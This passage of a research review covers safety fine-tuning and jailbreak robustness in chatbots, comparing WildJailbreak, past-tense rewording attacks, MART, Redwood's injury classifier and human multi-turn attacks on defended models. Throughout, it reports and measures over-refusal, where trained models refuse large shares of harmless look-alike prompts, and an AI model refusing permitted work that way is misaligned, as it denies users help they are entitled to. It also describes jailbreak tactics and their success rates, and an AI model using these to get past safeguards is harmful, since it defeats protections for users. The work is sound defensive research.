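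The formatting problem suggested earlier could produce the same result. Chatbot developers wrap each prompt in a template, fixed text that marks where the instruction and the reply begin. Bianchi and colleagues used one template for all their training examples, but Jain and colleagues do not describe the template they used for the red-team prompts.

Lyu and colleagues found that a mismatch between training and test templates can have a large effect on refusals. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on school maths problems in a template based on Alpaca's, which weakened its refusals. The model then answered 46% of direct harmful requests in that template, but only 8% of the same requests in a basic chat template. What a model learns in one format may carry over poorly to another, so refusals learned in one format might not appear in a test that uses another.

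The choice of judge probably explains less. A vague or evasive reply can lower a harm score even if it contains no refusal phrase, so phrase matching may have missed some improvement. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) rejects phrase matching because it undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models by an amount that depends on their style. But the phrase list would have caught the refusal that Jain and colleagues trained into their models. GPT-3.5's refusals often contain listed phrases too, so the models trained on them would probably have looked safer under either judge.

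Phrase matching may also have misclassified some harmful answers as refusals. Jain and colleagues counted Guanaco as answering 31% of plain requests, while Bianchi and colleagues read its replies to 50 malicious commands and found 24 (48%) unsafe. Guanaco often warned that something might be illegal and then helped anyway. The two teams used different requests, which may also explain part of the gap.

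The most plausible explanation is that Jain and colleagues' prompts were too unlike AdvBench's in form and content, or that their training had a formatting problem. A researcher could test this by rerunning their recipe with Bianchi and colleagues' commands in place of the raw red-team prompts, keeping the fixed refusal and the 20% share. If the model then refused most AdvBench requests, the prompts would be the main cause. If it still answered nearly all of them, the refusals or the training setup would more likely be the cause.

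### Harmful requests in an unfamiliar form

Bianchi and colleagues tested only direct requests, because they considered these the most common way to get harmful answers. They expected expert attackers to find ways to jailbreak their models. Tests with only direct requests can't show whether a model has learned a general concept of harm or has only learned to refuse short commands like those in its training data.

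Lyu and colleagues tested this more directly. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the maths problems again, with and without 2,483 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues. They then tested the models on direct harmful commands and on 100 prompts that began like a maths problem and ended by asking for a social media post encouraging dangerous behaviour. GPT-4 judged the replies, and only the most harmful rating counted as a success.

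| Template for training and testing | Direct requests, no safety examples | Direct requests, with safety examples | Maths-style requests, no safety examples | Maths-style requests, with safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic chat | 11% | 0.3% | 22% | 14% |
| Alpaca wording | 46% | 1.3% | 41% | 13% |
| Chat with safety prompt | 16% | 2.5% | 38% | 12% |

The safety examples nearly eliminated Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful answers to direct requests. They also reduced harmful answers to maths-style requests, but the model still answered 12% to 14% of them, compared with at most 4% before any of this fine-tuning. The maths-style prompts were all variations of one harmful request. The model could already refuse harmful requests before the fine-tuning, so the safety examples mostly preserved that ability instead of teaching it.

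Optimised suffixes are a harder test than plain harmful requests. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) repeated the recipe on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 2,000 safety examples, and a GCG search using only five suffix tokens still succeeded 56% of the time, as judged by phrase matching. The paper does not report the same attack on the model before the extra training, so it is unclear whether the safety examples helped.

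## Experiments with jailbreak prompts and harmless look-alikes

Bianchi and colleagues trained only on plain harmful requests, so their results can't show what jailbreak prompts would add. *WildTeaming at Scale* tests this. The researchers fine-tuned the same base model many times with different kinds of safety prompts in the data, then tested every version on plain harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless prompts.

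### Building jailbreaks from users' tactics

Language models wrote the training prompts, using jailbreak tactics that people had invented and the researchers had collected from chat logs. GPT-4 first wrote 50,050 plain harmful requests in 13 risk categories. To make a jailbreak, the researchers drew two to seven tactics at random and had GPT-4 or Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, rewrite a plain request using them. Two classifiers then discarded rewrites that had drifted off topic or lost their harmful intent.

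Recombining tactics gives far more variety than copying users' prompts. The 5,688 kinds of tactic can be combined in about 16 million ways, even using only two at a time. However, the recombined prompts may share the writing style of the models that produced them, which real users' jailbreaks would lack.

The finished dataset, WildJailbreak, also contains look-alikes, which are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. A plain look-alike might be a question about how to exterminate household pests. A jailbreak look-alike presents a harmless request using the role play, invented rules or coded language found in jailbreaks.

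| Type of prompt | Number | Target reply |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 50,050 | Refusal with an explanation, by GPT-3.5 |
| Harmful jailbreak | 82,728 | The refusal for the plain version of the request |
| Plain harmless look-alike | 50,050 | Helpful answer, by GPT-3.5 |
| Jailbreak-shaped harmless look-alike | 78,706 | Helpful answer, by GPT-3.5 |

The experiments include harmless look-alikes because a model can learn a shortcut, like the one Xhonneux and colleagues found in a model that classified prompts as harmful based on their grammar. If the model is trained to refuse every elaborate role play in the data, it can keep its loss low by refusing all elaborate role play.

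For the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model, which had no earlier refusal training. They trained it for two epochs on about 300,000 ordinary instructions and 200,000 WildJailbreak items, 50,000 of each type. They first removed refusals from the ordinary instruction data because some of the replies began by refusing and then complied.

### What each type of prompt added

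The table shows four of the tests. The plain requests are 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. The human templates are 300 prompts that put HarmBench requests inside jailbreaks from DAN, the human-written collection. The new WildJailbreak prompts are 2,000 jailbreaks the researchers built the same way as the training prompts. The look-alikes are harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. The researchers used the HarmBench classifier to identify harmful answers and GPT-4 to identify refusals.

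| Safety data added | Plain requests, ASR | Human templates, ASR | New WildJailbreak prompts, ASR | Harmless look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Existing public safety data | 66.0% | 27.3% | 67.7% | 0.4% |
| Plain harmful | 5.0% | 49.3% | 58.2% | 2.0% |
| Plain harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Jailbreaks | 32.1% | 44.3% | 1.0% | 54.8% |
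| Jailbreaks and their look-alikes | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| All harmful items, no harmless ones | 5.7% | 36.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| All four types | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

Training on plain prompts almost eliminated harmful answers to plain requests, but the model still answered 57.5% of the new jailbreaks. The rate without safety data was 71.0%, so refusal did generalise a little to jailbreaks.

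Generalisation from jailbreaks to plain harmful requests was also incomplete. A model trained on jailbreaks and their harmless look-alikes still answered 20.8% of plain harmful requests, even though each jailbreak in its training data contained a harmful request of the same general sort. The model seems to have learned to refuse partly in response to the jailbreak wording.

The full mixture did well on all four tests, with little loss of general ability. The score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, was 49.7%, compared with 49.5% without safety data, and the AlpacaEval score fell from 75.9% to 74.6%.

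The mixtures in this table may differ in size as well as type. A second series of models avoids that problem by mixing 150,000 ordinary instructions with matched amounts of each kind of safety data. Both the plain and jailbreak-shaped sets in this series include harmless items.

| Safety data added | Plain requests, ASR | Human templates, ASR | New WildJailbreak prompts, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2% | 74.7% | 72.5% |
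| 2,000 plain | 7.5% | 57.7% | 64.0% |
| 60,000 plain | 0.6% | 46.3% | 57.0% |
| 2,000 jailbreak-shaped | 32.1% | 42.0% | 10.8% |
| 60,000 jailbreak-shaped | 15.7% | 10.7% | 2.8% |
| 2,000 of all four types | 6.9% | 33.7% | 9.5% |
| 60,000 of all four types | 2.5% | 14.3% | 2.3% |

The type of training prompt mattered more than the number. Increasing the plain data thirtyfold lowered the attack success rate (ASR) on new WildJailbreak prompts by only 7 points. Training on 2,000 jailbreak-shaped items, about half of them harmless, lowered it far more than training on 60,000 plain ones. Extra data helped most against the human templates, where going from 2,000 to 60,000 items of all four types cut the ASR by more than half.

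The two models trained without safety data differ by 10 points on plain requests, although the only intended difference between them is the number of ordinary instructions. Rates can therefore shift for reasons other than safety data, and gaps of a few points in either table mean little. The gap between 57% and 3% is far too large for such shifts to explain.

### Existing public data, source by source

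Compared with no safety data, the public safety data slightly raised the ASR on plain requests, from 59.1% to 66.0%, but cut the ASR on human templates from 66.0% to 27.3%. It combined DAN, Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, and Safe-RLHF, a set of human preferences about safety. The researchers also trained on each source alone.

| Public data added | Plain requests, ASR | Human templates, ASR | New WildJailbreak prompts, ASR |
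|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% |
| DAN | 53.5% | 27.3% | 68.3% |
| HH-RLHF | 45.3% | 68.0% | 69.2% |
| Safe-RLHF | 77.4% | 69.3% | 69.0% |
| All three | 66.0% | 27.3% | 67.7% |

All of the improvement on human-written templates came from training on DAN, which is also the source of the test templates. Training on DAN barely changed the attack success rate on new WildJailbreak prompts, so the model had learned to refuse little beyond one family of jailbreaks.

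The training in the HH-RLHF row is the closest in these experiments to the 2023 recipe of Jain and colleagues. It lowered the ASR on plain requests by about 14 points but improved neither jailbreak test by more than 2. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 8.4% to 14.0%. The training seems to have taught refusal only weakly and not to have carried over to disguised requests, as one would expect from the tactic counts.

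However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of Anthropic's prompts. The researchers suspect that the target replies caused much of the problem. Preference data record which of two replies people liked better, and the better of two bad replies can still be harmful. The rise to 77.4% with Safe-RLHF fits this explanation. But better refusals alone would probably not have stopped the jailbreaks. The plain WildJailbreak prompts had carefully written refusals, and training on them still left the ASR on new jailbreaks at 57.5%.

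### What the harmless look-alikes did

The model trained on all the harmful items and no harmless examples refused 54.4% of harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks. Adding harmless examples reduced this to 1.6%, while the attack success rate on new WildJailbreak prompts rose slightly, from 0.2% to 1.7%.

XSTest, which uses short, direct prompts, would have revealed almost none of this problem. The model refused 10.0% of its harmless prompts when trained without look-alikes and 8.8% when trained with them. A developer who measures over-refusal only on short prompts could release a model that refuses half of harmless role play.

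The look-alikes also made the model safer against jailbreaks from other sources. Adding harmless examples to the full set of harmful ones lowered the ASR on human templates from 36.7% to 14.0%. Adding look-alikes to a training set of only jailbreaks lowered it from 44.3% to 16.0%. This seems odd at first, because the added examples train the model to answer.

The harmless look-alikes probably help by removing a shortcut. A model trained only on harmful jailbreaks can learn to refuse anything written in WildJailbreak's style, which does not help it refuse a DAN template written in a different style. When half the prompts in WildJailbreak's style are harmless, the model has to learn to identify the request inside the disguise, and that skill can carry over to other styles. The experiments did not test this explanation, and the mixtures with look-alikes may have had an advantage simply because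 they contained more data.

### Repairing models that already refuse

The Llama 2 base model had to learn to refuse from scratch. Developers more often want to strengthen a chatbot that already refuses most harmful requests, and over-refusal has been harder to avoid in that setting.

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, selected the WildJailbreak prompts that a particular model found hardest. They gave each of 5,000 harmful jailbreaks to the model 64 times and had three classifiers vote on every reply. The prompt's difficulty is its harmful rate:

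$$h(x)=\frac{\text{replies that at least two classifiers judged harmful}}{64}$$

They dropped prompts with a failure rate of 0, because there was nothing to correct, and the few with a rate of 1, because the model had given no safe reply to train on. That left 2,388 prompts for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 2,488 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained each model on the harder half of its remaining prompts, using one of its own safe replies to each prompt as the target.

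This method favours the prompts on which the model does worst, which restores a small part of the inner maximisation that red-team prompt mixing leaves out. But it selects from a fixed list and measures difficulty only once, before training, so the selection doesn't adapt as the model changes.

| Model | Training | WildJailbreak ASR | Jailbreak-shaped look-alikes refused | Ordinary harmless prompts refused |
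|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| 8B | Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| 8B | Hardest half and look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| 8B | Random half and look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |
| 3B | None | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| 3B | Hardest half | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| 3B | Hardest half and look-alikes | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |
| 3B | Random half and look-alikes | 6.8% | 52.4% | 13.7% |

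Gupta and colleagues trained models on jailbreaks alone, using either the hardest half or a random half. Both choices reduced the attack success rate to 1–3%, but refusals rose from 14–22% to 74–94% across two sets of harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks. The models also refused more ordinary harmless prompts, with the smaller model refusing about half of them after training on the hardest jailbreaks.

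The researchers then alternated each jailbreak with a look-alike that the model had answered, which recovered part of the loss. Refusals of look-alikes fell to 30–51% for the larger model and 52–72% for the smaller one, but the ASR rose by 2 to 6 points.

With look-alikes included, choosing the hardest prompts instead of random ones lowered the ASR by about 3 points but raised refusals of look-alikes by 11 to 19 points. The choice between hard and random prompts therefore mostly affected how readily the model refused.

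In a control run, training the smaller model on harmless prompts alone cut its ASR from 20.1% to 11.8%, so the jailbreaks did not cause the whole fall to about 1%. The same control slightly raised the larger model's ASR. In both models, the control changed refusals of harmless prompts much less than jailbreak training did.

These models refused far more look-alikes than the 1.6% in the WildJailbreak experiment, partly because they refused 14% or more before any of this training. They also saw much less harmless data. Gupta and colleagues added only about 1,200 look-alikes and no general instructions, while the WildJailbreak model trained on 300,000 ordinary instructions and about 100,000 harmless look-alikes. Half the examples in Gupta and colleagues' mixture taught the model not to comply, compared with a fifth in the WildJailbreak experiment. No experiment here separates the effects of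 these differences.

Larger models also over-refuse. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash without its written reasoning. They collected jailbreaks that got the model to comply with requests it refused when asked plainly, then trained it to answer each jailbreak as it had answered the plain request. About a thousand examples were enough for each model they trained. On ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful requests in jailbreak form, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 67.8% to 2.9%.

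The trained model also answered substantially fewer harmless look-alikes, averaging 75.5% across two test sets. Its attack success rate (ASR) averaged 5.7% across two sets of jailbreaks. A gentler version, which trained the model's internal activations to match those for the plain request, kept the answer rate at 88.3% but left the ASR at 38.1%. The harmless test sets contain only 191 prompts combined, so these answer rates are uncertain by ±6 points or more.

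Irpan and colleagues left look-alikes out of training to compare the methods in isolation. They call adding such data standard practice and expect a suitable mixture to address over-refusal. The WildJailbreak result supports that expectation, but later results from Gupta and colleagues suggest that a modest number of look-alikes may not be enough for a model that is already cautious.

### Adding one missing form

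The past-tense study by Andriushchenko and Flammarion examines the benefits and drawbacks of a targeted repair for jailbreaks that reword requests in the past tense. Against GPT-4o, a single rewording succeeded for 57% of requests, and trying up to 20 rewordings raised this to 88%. The change of tense, not the number of attempts, therefore accounts for most of the increase over direct requests.

With 20 rewordings, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 27% for Llama-3 8B, from 0% to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 0% to 74% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, the rate rose from 2% to 78%, though its answers often contained less useful detail. Rates were lower under a stricter judge, such as 65% for GPT-4o and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

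Rewording requests in the future tense worked less well than using the past tense, so a model can resist one change of tense and fail on another. Future-tense requests succeeded 61% of the time against GPT-4o but only 5% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that refusal training may contain more hypothetical and future-oriented requests than historical ones, or that models may treat questions about history as more innocent.

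To test the repair, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with the same short refusal. They kept these examples fixed and varied how many ordinary conversations they mixed in. The attack test used 50 other harmful requests, and the over-refusal test used 100 harmless prompts on similar topics. The numbers of conversations below are calculated from the shares.

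| Share of refusals in training | Ordinary conversations | Past-tense ASR | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | None | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | About 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | About 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | About 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | About 900 | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples nearly closed the gap. The mixture with 2% refusals let more attacks succeed but caused little over-refusal, and it compares well with Llama-3 8B, which had an attack success rate of 27% and refused 19% of the same harmless prompts. Raising the share of refusals above 5% did not improve safety further and greatly increased over-refusal.

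Bianchi and colleagues increased the number and the share of safety examples together. Here, by contrast, the number of refusals in the training data stayed at 394, but over-refusal still rose tenfold as their share grew. The balance of the data clearly matters, whatever effect the number of examples has.

The study tested over-refusal on ordinary conversations and did not separately measure refusals of harmless questions about how people did something in the past, which would be the natural look-alikes for these attacks. A model could therefore pass the over-refusal test and still refuse a history student's questions. The study also did not check whether the repair helped against future-tense requests or other rewordings.

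### Growing a small set of human prompts

Each of the methods so far depends on an existing collection of prompts. In *MART* (multi-round automatic red-teaming), Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2024) started with about 2,400 prompts written by people and had a language model write more as the target model improved.

The researchers labelled each human prompt by topic and by style of attack. They used about 1,700 for training and kept the rest for testing. The attacker and the target both began as copies of a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. The attacker first learned to read one human prompt and write another with the same topic and style. Each round then had four steps:

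1. The attacker writes new prompts that resemble those that succeeded in the previous round.
2. The target answers them, and two reward models score each answer for safety and helpfulness.
3. The attacker trains on the prompts that drew unsafe answers.
4. The target trains on its own answers that scored well for both safety and helpfulness.

This method is much closer to adversarial training than mixing in red-team prompts is, because its attacks are adapted to the current model. It replaces the search over tokens with a model that writes fluent prompts, which takes a small fraction of the compute. However, the attacker model learns to write variations on what worked before instead of searching for the worst case, and all of those variations derive from the human-written prompts.

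After four rounds, the share of held-out human prompts that drew unsafe answers fell from 31.4% to 4.8% as scored by the safety reward model, though human raters saw a smaller improvement. The same reward model was used to select the target's training answers, so the target may have learned to produce what that particular model scores as safe.

| Test prompts | Unsafe answers, reward model | Reduction | Unsafe answers, human raters | Reduction |
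|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the same collection | 31.4% to 4.8% | 85% | 17.2% to 8.0% | 53% |
| Anthropic's harmlessness data | 26.7% to 6.9% | 74% | 12.1% to 4.9% | 60% |

Human raters found that the target gave unsafe answers about half as often as before, which is still a substantial gain from 1,700 prompts. The gain was at least as large on Anthropic's data as on the researchers' own prompts. Human raters judged 4.2% and 1.6% of answers on the same two sets unsafe for Llama-2-70B-Chat, which Meta had trained with far more human red-teaming.

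Later rounds helped less. The reward-model rate on held-out prompts fell by 16 points in the first round and by about 1 in the fourth. By then only about 10% of the attacker's prompts drew unsafe answers, and Ge and colleagues found it hard to collect enough useful training data. They suggest adding human red-teamers or other attack methods at that point, which would also supply kinds of attack the attacker had never seen.

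Helpfulness scores fell by 3% to 4% between the first and fourth rounds on the researchers' own questions and barely changed on AlpacaEval. Requiring a high helpfulness score excluded blunt refusals from the training data, which may have limited over-refusal. But the helpfulness tests used ordinary questions, and the WildJailbreak results show that such tests can miss many refusals of harmless look-alikes.

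MART also covers only single prompts. *MTSA* (2025) extends automated red-teaming over repeated rounds to conversations with several turns.

### New requests in familiar disguises

The largest gains in these experiments came from tests that put new harmful requests into familiar forms. The new WildJailbreak prompts used HarmBench requests that were absent from the training data, but their tactics came from the 500 most common kinds in the same collection, and the rewriting method was nearly the same. The past-tense test used new requests in the tense the model had just been trained on. MART's held-out prompts came from the same pool as its training prompts. The falls to 1.7%, 0% and 4.8% show that refusal generalises well from one harmful request to another, but they are much weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds of attack.

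The table shows more mixed results on WildGuardMix, a separate collection of jailbreaks that Gupta and colleagues also used.

| Training | Test from another source | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, all four types | DAN templates | 66.0% | 14.0% |
| DAN templates | New WildJailbreak prompts | 71.0% | 68.3% |
| Hardest half and look-alikes, 8B | WildGuardMix jailbreaks | 3.2% | 2.9% |
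| Random half and look-alikes, 8B | WildGuardMix jailbreaks | 3.2% | 4.4% |
| Hardest half and look-alikes, 3B | WildGuardMix jailbreaks | 6.5% | 1.8% |

Varied training prompts transferred better than narrow ones. A model trained on thousands of recombined tactics became much more resistant to DAN templates, while a model trained on DAN templates barely improved against the recombined tactics. This supports collecting many kinds of tactics, but DAN was not entirely new to the first model, because the researchers took their tactics from chatbot conversations in which users attempting jailbreaks had probably pasted similar templates.

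For the 8-billion-parameter model, adding harmless look-alikes reduced over-refusal but also removed nearly all of the gain on WildGuardMix. Training on jailbreaks alone had lowered the attack success rate there from 3.2% to 0.3% or 0.9%, but much of that apparent protection may have been a general tendency to refuse any elaborate prompt. However, the initial 3.2% left little room for improvement, and the smaller model kept a clear gain.

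MART's results on Anthropic's data show that its training transfers to prompts by other writers, but those prompts are mostly direct, so they don't test new disguises. The fall to 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash doesn't show how well training works against new disguises either, because Irpan and colleagues tested on a mixture of jailbreaks, only some of which were used in training.

A more direct test would be to train a model on every family of tactics except one, such as coded language, and then attack it with that family. WildJailbreak makes this possible because its makers chose the tactics for each prompt. They warn that the rewriting model sometimes failed to use a tactic it was given, so a researcher would also need to check that the excluded family does not appear in the training prompts.

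## Trials with human attackers

Most of the experiments so far scored models on fixed sets of prompts. A person attacking a chatbot can read a refusal, change the request and try again, so some researchers have instead measured how much effort it takes to find a new failure.

### Why an attacker's time is a separate measure

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, propose two measures for systems that fail too rarely for random testing to reveal much: the failure rate on a set of adversarial examples, and the difficulty of finding a new example that makes the system fail.

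Testing models on a fixed set of prompts makes them easy to compare, but the attack success rate on those prompts can fall close to zero even when finding a new attack takes only slightly more work than before.

Time has a simple interpretation if an attacker finds failures at a steady average rate of one every T minutes. The chance of finding at least one within t minutes is then

$$1-e^{-t/T}$$

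Doubling T means the attacker needs twice as long for the same chance of success. In practice, attackers rarely succeed at a steady rate, because they learn as they go and sometimes run out of ideas. T also depends on who the attackers are, what tools they have, and how bad a reply must be to count as a failure.

### Redwood Research's injury filter

In a study that predates ChatGPT, Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used a language model to add a fourth sentence to three-sentence story excerpts. A classifier then scored each continuation and rejected any in which a character seemed to be injured. The researchers wanted the classifier to reject every continuation that contained an injury.

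They first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled excerpts, and then collected attacks on it in three rounds:

| Round | Source of the attacks | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contractors writing by hand | 1,492 |
| 2 | GPT-3 paraphrasing the contractors' examples | 12,514 |
| 3 | Contractors using a rewriting tool | 4,904 |

The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier, removing one ordinary excerpt for every attack they added. About 11% of the final classifier's labelled examples came from attacks.

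This resembles red-team prompt mixing, since most of the data was ordinary and the attacks were written by people or paraphrased from their work. However, the contractors wrote their attacks against versions of the classifier, which the researchers updated between rounds and partway through two of the rounds. The procedure therefore kept some of the inner search that mixing leaves out.

Contractors then attacked the original and final classifiers again. The last column applies the formula above.

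| Contractors' tools | Classifier | Average time per failure | 95% interval | Chance of a failure within an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 20 minutes | 16 to 24 | 95% |
| None | Final | 44 minutes | 31 to 67 | 74% |
| Rewriting tool | Original | 13 minutes | 12 to 14 | 99% |
| Rewriting tool | Final | 26 minutes | 24 to 29 | 90% |

Training on the attacks roughly doubled the time contractors needed to attack the model successfully, with or without the tool. However, someone using the tool would probably still succeed within an hour.

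The final classifier resisted the attacks that contractors had made against earlier classifiers, so testing it only on those would not have shown how quickly people could find new ones. The new attacks worked nearly as well on the earlier classifiers, which suggests that the final classifier's weaknesses had been there from the start.

Performance on ordinary stories did not suffer, but the researchers detected no improvement either. In a random test set of 100,033 excerpts, the original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries and rejected about a quarter of the harmless continuations. With so few misses, even a test set this large was too small to show a difference between the classifiers.

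### The blatant failures that remained

Most of the contractors' successes against the final classifier were borderline and tended to imply an injury, for example by hinting that a character had died earlier. One of the researchers, using the same tool, took about an hour to get the classifier to accept a continuation in which a character unmistakably dies.

The 26-minute average is therefore how long it took to find a weak failure, and it reflects the habits of one group of contractors. The study gives no comparable time for a researcher looking for blatant failures in the original classifier, so we can't tell whether training made such failures harder to find.

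Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), reassessed the project a few months later in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. He wrote that the first announcement had been too positive in tone and that the team had fallen well short of its aim. A colleague had since found more blatant failures, one of them in about 40 minutes.

The reassessment suggests several reasons. The contractors had pushed the classifier's score as low as they could, which led them to write about ambiguous injuries, so the training data contained few blatant ones. Many contractors also reused simple tricks, and retraining the classifier more often might have forced them to find others. The classifier was small, too, and had barely learned from the attacks. With the cut-off at 50% instead of the very strict one used in the study, it let through more than 99% of held-out attacks made with the tool.

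Ziegler also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise features typical of the attacks. If so, it had become more likely to flag text that resembled the contractors' work without getting much better at recognising injuries. The WildJailbreak experiments later showed a similar shortcut in chatbots.

The poor choices in the training process could explain the result, so he did not present the project as proof that adversarial training fails. The project is better evidence that a careless version of the method gives limited protection.

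### What carries over to a chatbot

The measurement method is the easiest part to apply to chatbots. Researchers can give the same people two versions of a chatbot, hide which is which, and record how long they take to get a harmful answer from each. The warning about attackers also applies, since a model that slows down hired contractors may not slow down an expert.

These numbers don't apply to chatbots. The injury filter could be very strict because the story generator could try again, up to 100 times, whenever the filter rejected a sentence. A chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be nearly useless.

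The two systems also fail for different reasons. The filter let an injury through when it failed to recognise that the text described one, so a more capable model would probably have done better. A chatbot must be capable to give a dangerous answer, and it may recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it. Greater capability could help it recognise the harm in a disguised request, but could also let it answer disguised requests that would confuse a weaker model.

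Finally, the filter checked one short passage at a time. Someone talking to a chatbot can spread a request over several messages, none of which looks harmful by itself.

### Anthropic's trials and the dispute over size

The trials that produced Anthropic's red-team collection also compared how well different chatbots withstood attack. Ganguli and colleagues assigned them to workers at random. They compared the chatbots on the workers' own ratings of success and on the harmlessness score the preference model gave the worst reply in each conversation, but did not time the attacks.

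| Type of model | Effect of size on workers' ratings | Effect of size on harmlessness score | Compared with the plain model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No clear trend | No clear trend | – |
| Prompted to behave well | No clear trend | No clear trend | Little difference |
| Rejection sampling | No clear trend | No clear trend | Much harder to attack |
| Reinforcement learning | No clear trend | Larger models scored as safer | Safer on the harmlessness score at the largest size |

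Human trials can change a conclusion, as they did for prompted models. In Anthropic's earlier tests on a fixed set of prompts, instructions to behave well made these models less toxic. But people who could adapt their attacks got harmful replies from them about as easily as from models without the instructions.

Models with rejection sampling were the hardest to attack overall, though often because they gave evasive replies. At 52 billion parameters, the reinforcement-learning model matched the rejection-sampling model on the harmlessness score. Both types still gave many harmful replies. Across all the models, workers succeeded more often when they asked for advice on committing violence than when they tried to draw out offensive language.

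Larger reinforcement-learning models were harder to attack as measured by the preference model, but they had been trained to maximise that model's score. Workers' ratings did not confirm the trend. Those ratings are noisy, and the noise could have hidden a real effect. But the larger models could also have been better at producing responses that the preference model scores highly, without being harder to attack.

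The researchers trained each chatbot with a preference model of the same size, so the 52-billion-parameter chatbot also learned from a much larger preference model than the 2.7-billion-parameter one did. A larger preference model may judge responses better, which could have made the larger chatbot safer even if the chatbot's own size made no difference.

Mazeika and colleagues later found no correlation between size and robustness within six families of models, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. For example, GCG succeeded 31.8% of the time against the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat and 30.2% against the 13-billion-parameter version. Differences between families were much larger, which led the researchers to conclude that training data and methods matter far more than size. They present this as a revision of Anthropic's finding, but the two studies differ in several ways:

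| Feature | Ganguli and colleagues | Mazeika and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 324 crowdworkers | Mostly algorithms |
| Goal of each attack | Chosen by the worker | Taken from a fixed list |
| Form of attack | Conversation, usually one to four turns | Single prompt |
| Models compared | One company's, with the same recipe at each size | Six families from several developers |
| Measure | Degree of harm | Whether the model attempted the harmful task |

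The studies disagree less than they appear to. Three of Anthropic's four model types showed no clear trend with size on either measure, which fits the later result from Mazeika and colleagues. The fourth type, which did show a trend, was trained in a particular way on human red-team data, and Mazeika and colleagues did not repeat that training at different sizes. Larger models may gain more from this training, but the trend could also come from the larger judge or a flaw in the score, and the Anthropic trials can't distinguish between these explanations.

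These trials are also only indirect evidence about red-team prompt mixing, because Anthropic's chatbots learned from the preference model's scores rather than from prompts paired with refusals.

### Conversations with defended models

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* tests human attackers against models that already looked secure. Researchers at Scale AI tested four defences applied to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. RR and the commercial system CYGNET disrupt the model's internal activity when it starts to produce something harmful. LAT trains the model against worst-case changes to its internal activity, and DERTA trains it to refuse even after it has begun a harmful reply.

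The attackers were experienced, and most had tested at least three leading models before release. They used an ordinary chat window and could not see the model's internals. For each of 240 harmful requests, one person had up to 30 minutes to attack the model, and sometimes one or two others then tried from scratch. An attack counted as a success only if both a human reviewer and GPT-4o approved it.

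The researchers also ran six automated single-prompt attacks and counted a request as answered if any attack worked. For CYGNET, they quoted automated results from its developers' paper. The last column is an estimate, explained below.

| Defence | ASR, automated attacks combined | ASR, human conversations | Average time per success | Estimated time including failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 8.3% | 51.7% | 13.9 minutes | 42 minutes |
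| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% | 17.3 minutes | 27 minutes |
| CYGNET | 0.0% | 70.4% | 16.5 minutes | 29 minutes |
| DERTA | 68.3% | 87.9% | 12.6 minutes | 17 minutes |

Human attackers got harmful answers to more than half the requests under every defence. Automated tests were also a poor guide to how the defences ranked against people. RR and LAT were almost equally secure against automated attacks but 24 points apart against human ones. CYGNET had a perfect automated score but did worse than RR in conversation with human attackers.

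The average times seem to contradict the success rates, because successful attacks on RR were quicker than those on LAT or CYGNET even though RR resisted most often. But these averages leave out the attempts that failed. Ziegler and colleagues instead divided all the time their contractors spent by the number of successes. We can approximate that figure here by assuming that each unanswered request used up one full 30-minute attempt. If a is the human ASR and m is the average time of a success, the total time per success is about

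$$m+30\cdot\frac{1-a}{a}$$

By this estimate, RR took attackers the most time and DERTA the least, which matches the success rates. The estimate is rough because some people may have given up early and some requests took more than one attempt. It still shows why a trial should report the time spent on failures.

The comparison between people and algorithms is harder to interpret because people could send many messages, while every automated attack had a single turn. About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn. Either the human attackers or the longer conversations could account for most of the gap. The researchers suggest a trial that limits people to one message, which would help to separate the two explanations. They also point out that human attacks cost orders of magnitude more than automated ones, so equal budgets might give different results.

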